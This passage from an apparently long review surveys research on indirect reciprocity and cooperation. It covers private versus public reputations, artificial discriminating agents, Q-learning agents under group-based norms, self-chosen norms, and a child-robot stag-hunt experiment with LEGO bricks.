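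In *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, Murase and Hilbe (2024) showed that the conflicting results depend on how closely opinions are correlated. If Ann thinks Ben is good, the agreement rate is the chance that Carl does too. It is 1 when reputations are public. If only one person sees each interaction and nobody gossips, Carl's opinion is independent of Ann's. No cooperative norm can then keep out every rare alternative, so none is evolutionarily stable. Ann can't use her view of Ben to predict how Carl will judge her for helping or refusing Ben, so she does best by helping everybody or nobody. Murase and Hilbe point out that a mixture of strategies might still sustain cooperation.

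If everyone watches every interaction but judges it privately, with a 2% error rate, the agreement rate is 0.5 under stern judging and about 0.98 under simple standing. Stern judging is then unstable however large the benefit b, and simple standing is stable only if b is roughly between one and two times the cost c. There is an upper limit, even though larger benefits usually favour cooperation, because Carl thinks well of about half the people Ann considers bad when errors are rare. If Ann refuses to help one of them, she saves c but has a 50% chance of losing Carl's good opinion, which is worth b. When b is more than twice c, she does better by helping everyone. Santos and colleagues use a ratio of b to c of 5, at which neither norm is stable.

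Gossip brings opinions closer together. For b/c = 5 and a 2% error rate, stern judging becomes stable in Murase and Hilbe's equations once the agreement rate passes about 0.60. But at that point only 56% of interactions end in a donation, and reaching 90% requires an agreement rate of about 0.95. Murase and Hilbe suggest that opinions align more easily in small groups, which would make the assumption of public reputations more reasonable for a hunter-gatherer camp than for a city.

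Researchers still use that assumption because it makes the mathematics manageable. Glynatsi and colleagues used it in 2025, and the model in *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity* used it in 2026.

### An artificial agent among people who disagree

Fernando Santos has since worked on private reputations himself. In *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, Pires and Santos (2025) asked whether a machine could make up for the lack of agreement. Pires (2025) explains in *The Impact of Artificial Agents in Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* that the punishment dilemma arises because people without gossip can't easily tell whether a refusal was exploitation or punishment. Discriminators who punish a defector may therefore lose their own good reputation.

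The model has 100 simulated people, each of whom always helps, never helps or discriminates, and they imitate more successful strategies. Each person has some share of their interactions with an artificial agent. They can't imitate the agent, whose strategy is fixed. The agent can represent many copies of a chatbot that share one set of opinions. The simulated people judge one another by the norm under study, but they judge the agent by image scoring, because research suggests that people judge machines by their actions rather than their intentions. Pires and Santos mainly measure how often people help other people.

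Without the agent, cooperation stays close to zero under stern judging, simple standing and shunning, even when b is much larger than c. It is higher under image scoring, since observers who ignore the recipient's reputation can't disagree about it, but stays below 65%.

A discriminating agent raises cooperation under all four norms. Under simple standing, a small share of interactions with the agent is enough for very high cooperation. Stern judging and shunning require a larger share, but cooperation then jumps to almost 100%. By contrast, an agent that always helps reduces cooperation under image scoring and simple standing, and one that never helps reduces it in most cases.

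The discriminating agent works because it has better information than people do. In the equations, the agent treats itself as a good recipient, so under all four norms it rates anyone who helps it as good and anyone who refuses as bad. Each meeting with the agent therefore clearly tests a person's behaviour, and the agent then gives more of its help to people who cooperate. The gap between people's opinions of cooperators and defectors also widens.

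After the change, most people help unconditionally and leave discrimination to the agent. If everyone else helps unconditionally, a defector loses only the agent's help, so the agent's share of interactions multiplied by b must be greater than c to deter defection. With b at 3 and c at 1, the agent would have to take part in more than a third of each person's interactions. Under simple standing, more human discriminators remain, which may be why a smaller share is enough.

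More cooperation doesn't always mean more agreement. The agent reduces disagreement under stern judging and simple standing but increases it under shunning, where people had mostly agreed that everyone was bad. If people apply stern judging to the agent as well as to each other, cooperation starts to spread at a lower benefit, but disagreement stays at its maximum and the punishment dilemma remains unresolved.

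This only partly answers the objection about public reputations. It shows that cooperation can survive private opinions if one well-informed agent rewards cooperators often enough, but cooperation depends on that agent more under stern judging than under simple standing. The agent would also have to stay in place, because without it, almost everyone in the model defects when b is 3. No people took part in the study, but in 2025 Pires was developing experiments to find out which norms people use with machines and with each other.

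## Learning agents, divided populations and children playing with robots

Nearly all the populations described so far change by imitation, but software agents often learn by trial and error. In Q-learning, an agent keeps a table with an estimated payoff for each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, then moves that estimate a little towards the payoff it received.

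An imitator copies a whole strategy from someone for whom it already works, whereas a Q-learner learns only from its own experience. Helping immediately lowers its payoff, and any reward comes later from somebody else, so it has to learn that a good reputation is worth that loss.

### Two groups under one norm

Smit and Santos (2024) asked in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* what happens when agents also belong to groups. They cite research on Airbnb, where hosts can see guests' ratings but accept guests with distinctly African American names less often. In their model, 90% of the population belongs to a majority and 10% to a minority, and reputations are public.

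The norm has two halves, one for judging how a donor treats members of its own group and one for judging how it treats outsiders. Each half can be any of the 16 second-order norms, so there are 16 × 16 = 256 norms. A donor's strategy specifies separately whether to help good insiders, bad insiders, good outsiders and bad outsiders, so there are 16 strategies. Each group uses one of them.

Smit and Santos measure fairness by dividing the average payoff of the worse-off group by that of the better-off group, so a value of 1 means the groups do equally well. The cooperation rate alone could hide the exclusion of a minority. If majority members help only each other, up to 81% of meetings can still end in a donation, because 81% of meetings are between two majority members.

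They first tested every combination of a norm and two group strategies for stability, with b at 5, c at 1 and error rates of 1%. A combination is stable if a rare agent in either group can't gain by switching to another strategy. Only 352 of the 65,536 combinations were stable.

| Majority's strategy | Minority's strategy | Stable combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Never helps | Never helps | 256 |
| Ignores group membership | Ignores group membership | 18 |
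| Treats the groups differently | Never helps | 68 |
| Treats the groups differently | Treats the groups differently | 10 |

Universal defection is stable under all 256 norms. If the majority never helps, the minority can't sustain cooperation even among its own members, but a majority can go on cooperating beside a minority that never helps.

A simple calculation, which is not from Smit and Santos, explains the asymmetry. Suppose the majority refuses everyone. A minority member with a good reputation can then expect help only from its own group, which makes up 10% of potential donors, so the reputation is worth at most 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 points. The member gives up 1 point to earn it. If instead the minority refuses everyone, a good reputation is worth up to 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points to a majority member. By this reasoning, a minority could cooperate on its own once it made up more than a fifth of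 the population.

When a norm applies the same rule to both kinds of meeting, the outcome is fair, but sometimes only because nobody helps anyone. A norm with a different rule for each can produce a society in which the majority helps its own members and the minority gets nothing, but it can also support cooperation that is both high and fair. The best results for both cooperation and fairness come from norms that use either stern judging or simple standing for each kind of meeting, and the two rules need not match.

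Cooperation also remains high if observers use one of these two norms within groups and image scoring between groups. This could be useful where people know little about outsiders, because image scoring doesn't require knowing the recipient's reputation. The reverse arrangement fails because image scoring within groups destroys cooperation.

### From stable norms to learnable ones

Smit and Santos then replaced the stability test with 50 Q-learners, 45 in the majority and 5 in the minority. Each agent credits any help it receives to its own most recent act as a donor. If Q is the estimated payoff of that act, the updates are

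Q ← (1 − λ)Q − λc, when the agent helps

Q ← (1 − λ)Q + λb, when the agent later receives help

where λ, the learning rate, is 0.1. If the agent meets a donor who refuses, Q simply shrinks by a tenth. The feedback is noisy. About half the time, an agent becomes a donor again before it has been a recipient, and its earlier act then brings no reward at all.

Even with b raised to 10 times c, some norms that had passed the stability test failed to produce fair cooperation among the learners, losing cooperation, fairness or both. Stern judging and its close variants lost very little of either.

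Fewer norms succeed with learning agents than in a stability test because the test starts with a population that already cooperates and checks whether it will continue to, while learners must first reach cooperation. Under some norms, few starting points lead there. Even under stern judging, when b is smaller, cooperation depends on how many agents begin with estimates that make them discriminators.

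### Does reputation work for learners?

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, had reached a more pessimistic result with ten Q-learners. In their game, both players decide simultaneously whether to help each other, and a central authority assigns reputations by stern judging. When b was five times c, the agents cooperated hardly more than under a norm that labels everyone bad regardless of behaviour. Imitation models predict cooperation of 70% or more for a group of ten at that ratio. Even when b was ten times c, the agents' cooperation reached only about 40%.

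Anastassacos and colleagues argue that reputation requires agents to agree on which label deserves help and, if no authority assigns the labels, on how to assign them. Under stern judging, universal defection is still stable, because a good label is worthless while nobody rewards it. Reputation therefore turns the dilemma into something like a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best if all cooperate but a lone cooperator does worst. Agents that start out acting almost at random tend to learn to defect before a good label has any value.

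They tested two remedies. The first was to add agents that always discriminate and never learn. Once these made up 20% of the population, the learners reliably cooperated and became discriminators themselves. The payoffs show why about a fifth is enough. In a group of ten, two discriminators are 22% of the agents a learner can meet, so with b at 5, a good label earns the learner about 1.1 more points on average in the next encounter, slightly more than the 1 point the learner gives up by helping.

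The second remedy mixed each agent's payoff with the payoff it would get from playing against a copy of itself. This raised cooperation to 75% at most, because some agents learned to help those labelled good while others learned to help those labelled bad. With both remedies, the population needed only 5% discriminators to reach 90% cooperation.

*Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) disputes the pessimism, including that of Smit and Santos. Chiva Gil is a doctoral researcher at the University of Amsterdam, on a project that also funds Santos. In simulations of 500 Q-learners, stern judging and simple standing led to cooperation without fixed agents or altered payoffs, while image scoring and shunning led to mutual defection.

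Under the two successful norms, discrimination and defection compete at first, and cooperation spreads rapidly once enough agents discriminate. This takes fewer discriminators under stern judging than under simple standing. Payoffs alone don't explain the difference, because in a large population with few errors, discriminators start to earn more than defectors when their share passes c/b under either norm. The threshold is the same because both norms judge the treatment of good recipients the same way. Agents that help bad recipients may account for the difference, since they lose their good label under stern judging but keep it under simple standing.

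Chiva Gil attributes the earlier failures largely to the choice of algorithm and to what the agents can observe. A population ends up cooperating if it passes the tipping point before defectors dominate. Some randomness in the updates made this more likely, as did learning rates that depend on how often an agent has tried an action in a given situation.

Chiva Gil's agents also observe their own reputation, which lets them learn directly how much a good one benefits them. Anastassacos and colleagues don't make clear whether their agents do the same. Their agents' strategies can depend on both players' reputations, but their description of the learning step mentions only the opponent's.

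The new results make it hard to argue that Q-learners can't use reputations, but they are preliminary. The three-page paper reporting them doesn't rerun the ten-agent experiment with each change made separately, so it is still unclear how much the algorithm, the information and the larger population each contributed to the improvement.

Reputation may also help learners by changing how much weight they give to different sources of information. It does so in *Emergence of cooperation* (2026), where cooperation rises without any direct reward for helping.

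### Who chooses the norm?

All the successes so far depend on a norm that the modeller imposes. In *Cooperation with Bottom-up Reputation Dynamics*, Xu, García and Handfield (2019) let each agent carry its own norm as well as its own strategy. With 16 norms and four strategies, there were 64 types of agent, and successful types spread by imitation. The model used the same errors and payoffs as Santos and colleagues' model of small societies.

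In the smallest populations, cooperation collapsed to 7% of its level under the best imposed norm, and in populations of 50 or more it collapsed to about 3%. Defectors made up over 80% of the population in the long run, and no norm became dominant.

The norm an agent uses to judge others has almost no effect on its own payoff, so a bad norm can spread by chance. Suppose a population of 50 discriminators uses stern judging. An agent that also discriminates but judges by a useless norm gets the same payoff as everyone else, so its type has a 2% chance of taking over. If it does, labels no longer identify defectors, who can then invade. Discriminators using any of the four familiar norms can resist direct invasion by defectors, but not this indirect route. Xu and colleagues compare a reputation system to a public good that individuals can damage without hurting themselves.

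This seems to contradict Pacheco and colleagues' simulation, in which stern judging prevailed. But that simulation had tribes competing with each other, which penalized bad norms, and Xu and colleagues' single population has no equivalent pressure.

Limiting which norms agents can choose restores some cooperation. When they could choose only between stern judging and simple standing, cooperation reached 85% of the level under the best imposed norm. Adding shunning as a third option cut that to 46%, and a choice between stern judging and image scoring gave 36%. Agents can apparently tolerate some disagreement about norms if the norms are similar.

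Xu and colleagues assumed that exploration is rare. They doubted that more of it would help, arguing that it tends to harm cooperation when the norm is imposed. But in Santos and colleagues' simulations the effect depended on the norm, so it is still unclear how exploration affects freely chosen norms.

Q-learners also have trouble choosing norms. When Anastassacos and colleagues let agents learn how to assign labels as well as how to respond to them, cooperation failed, partly because agents received no reward for judging well. Making half the population fixed discriminators raised cooperation among the rest to only 30%. Adding the payoff from playing against a copy of itself to each agent's reward raised cooperation to 80%.

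In that last case, the learners settled on image scoring about 75% of the time. Image scoring usually gives discriminators a reason to stop discriminating, but here half the population could never stop, which may have protected the norm.

In *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos (2026) instead tried a central learner that repeatedly chooses one of the 16 norms for a population of 100 imitators, each of whom always helps, never helps or discriminates. The learner's reward is the level of cooperation. It sees only a sample of interactions, which shows whether the donor helped and the recipient's reputation. It can't see anyone's strategy, and a refusal to help someone with a bad reputation, for instance, could come from a discriminator or a defector.

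Pires and colleagues varied the sample from 1 interaction per step to 1,000 and tested the trained learner from every possible starting mix of strategies. With one interaction, the learner did about as well as choosing norms at random. Larger samples generally led to more cooperation, from a wider range of starting points, but they didn't help populations made up mostly of unconditional helpers and defectors. Both types ignore reputations, so changing the norm has little effect on what they do.

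Even with large samples, the learner produced less cooperation than keeping a good norm in place. A learned policy might be more useful where conditions change, but the benefit, the cost and the error rates stayed constant in these tests. Training also worked best when the learner gathered experience from many copies of the population at once, which isn't possible with a real society. Pires and colleagues describe the work as in progress. The objection about imposed norms still applies, because a central authority sets the norm, even though it now learns which one to set.

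### Children and a LEGO-playing robot

In *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions* (2025), Neto, Pires, Filipa Correia and Santos report an experiment with people, which is rare in this line of work. They recruited 131 children aged 8 to 10 at one public school in a Western European country.

The game was a stag hunt with LEGO bricks. A child and a small robot each started with three bricks and chose whether to play them. If both played, each ended up with five. If only one played, that player lost all three and the other kept three. If neither played, both kept three. The bricks went into a shared tower.

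Each participant first watched the robot play with another child, whom the researchers had told to play the bricks. The robot played in one condition and refused in the other. The participant then played with the robot alone. Neto and colleagues excluded fifteen children who later ignored the instruction to play when acting as the demonstration partner, leaving 58 in each condition. Of the children who had seen the robot cooperate, 81% played their bricks, compared with 36% of those who had seen it refuse.

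The difference is large and clearly shows that the children used what they had seen. It is less certain that it shows indirect reciprocity. In the donation game, a donor always gives something up by helping. In a stag hunt, a child gains by playing if the robot is likely enough to play too. A child who wants the most bricks should play whenever the robot is more than 60% likely to play, since a 60% chance of five bricks is worth as much on average as three for certain. The children may therefore have been predicting the robot's next move rather than rewarding its conduct. Neto and colleagues acknowledge that trust plays a part and suggest using other games to separate it from indirect reciprocity.

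The experiment also can't show which norm the children used. The robot's first partner always cooperated, so the children judged only how the robot treated a cooperative child, and the verdicts in that case are the same under all four norms.

A researcher outside the room controlled the robot, which did not learn during the experiment. Neto and colleagues ran simulations with the two observed rates to test whether a robot could learn to cooperate with such children. In each round, the learning algorithm met a new simulated child who had seen its previous move. The child played with probability 0.81 if the algorithm had cooperated and 0.36 if it had refused.

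At these rates, an algorithm that keeps cooperating earns an average of 0.81 × 5 = 4.05 bricks per round, while one that always refuses earns 3. But the first cooperative move after a refusal earns an average of only 0.36 × 5 = 1.8 bricks, because the next child has just seen the algorithm refuse. Cooperating can therefore look like a mistake unless the algorithm does it again.

Two simple learning algorithms overcame this and cooperated about 95% and 93% of the time, and a third managed about 60%. Neto and colleagues had tuned the first two to maximize cooperation in this game but not the third, so the comparison is uneven. The simulations also assume that children would respond the same way over thousands of rounds, whereas the experiment measured one decision per child, immediately after one demonstration. Some of the 36% who trusted an uncooperative robot may have been excited by its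 novelty, which would wear off.

### Santos on designing for cooperation

Santos has long seen artificial agents as a way to influence cooperation as well as a subject of study. Paiva, Santos and Santos, in *Engineering Pro-Sociality with Autonomous Agents*, envisioned machines that encourage people to help others, for instance by volunteering or giving to charity. In *Prosocial dynamics in multiagent systems* (2024), Santos argues that AI offers new ways to engineer cooperation and reduce conflict in groups of people and machines. He adds that learning algorithms improve the simulations researchers use to study these groups.

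The talk abstract *Dynamics of Cooperation and Conflict in Multiagent Systems* (Santos, 2024) names three things a designer can influence: reputation systems, agents with fixed strategies, and recommendation algorithms, which may contribute to polarization. The simulations give some support to the first two. Fixed discriminators helped both the learners in Anastassacos and colleagues' study and the imitators in Pires and Santos's study of private reputations, though agents that always help could do harm in the latter study.

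In *Collective cooperative intelligence*, Barfuss, Flack, Santos and colleagues (2025) propose a research programme that bears on the dispute about learners. Simple models of evolving populations can show why cooperation arises, but they leave out much of how individuals think and of their surroundings. Simulations of learning agents can include these things, but they take a lot of computing power and are hard to interpret. Barfuss and colleagues recommend describing the average course of learning with equations, as researchers already do for imitation, and then working out which details of an algorithm affect the whole group.

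They also warn that reciprocity is hard to stabilize among many, mostly anonymous participants. Chiva Gil presents reputation as a promising answer to that problem, because designers can publish reputations without controlling what the agents want. So far, the evidence for learning agents comes from simulations in which a central authority labels everyone by a single norm. Chiva Gil plans to replace that authority with gossip that may be noisy or dishonest.
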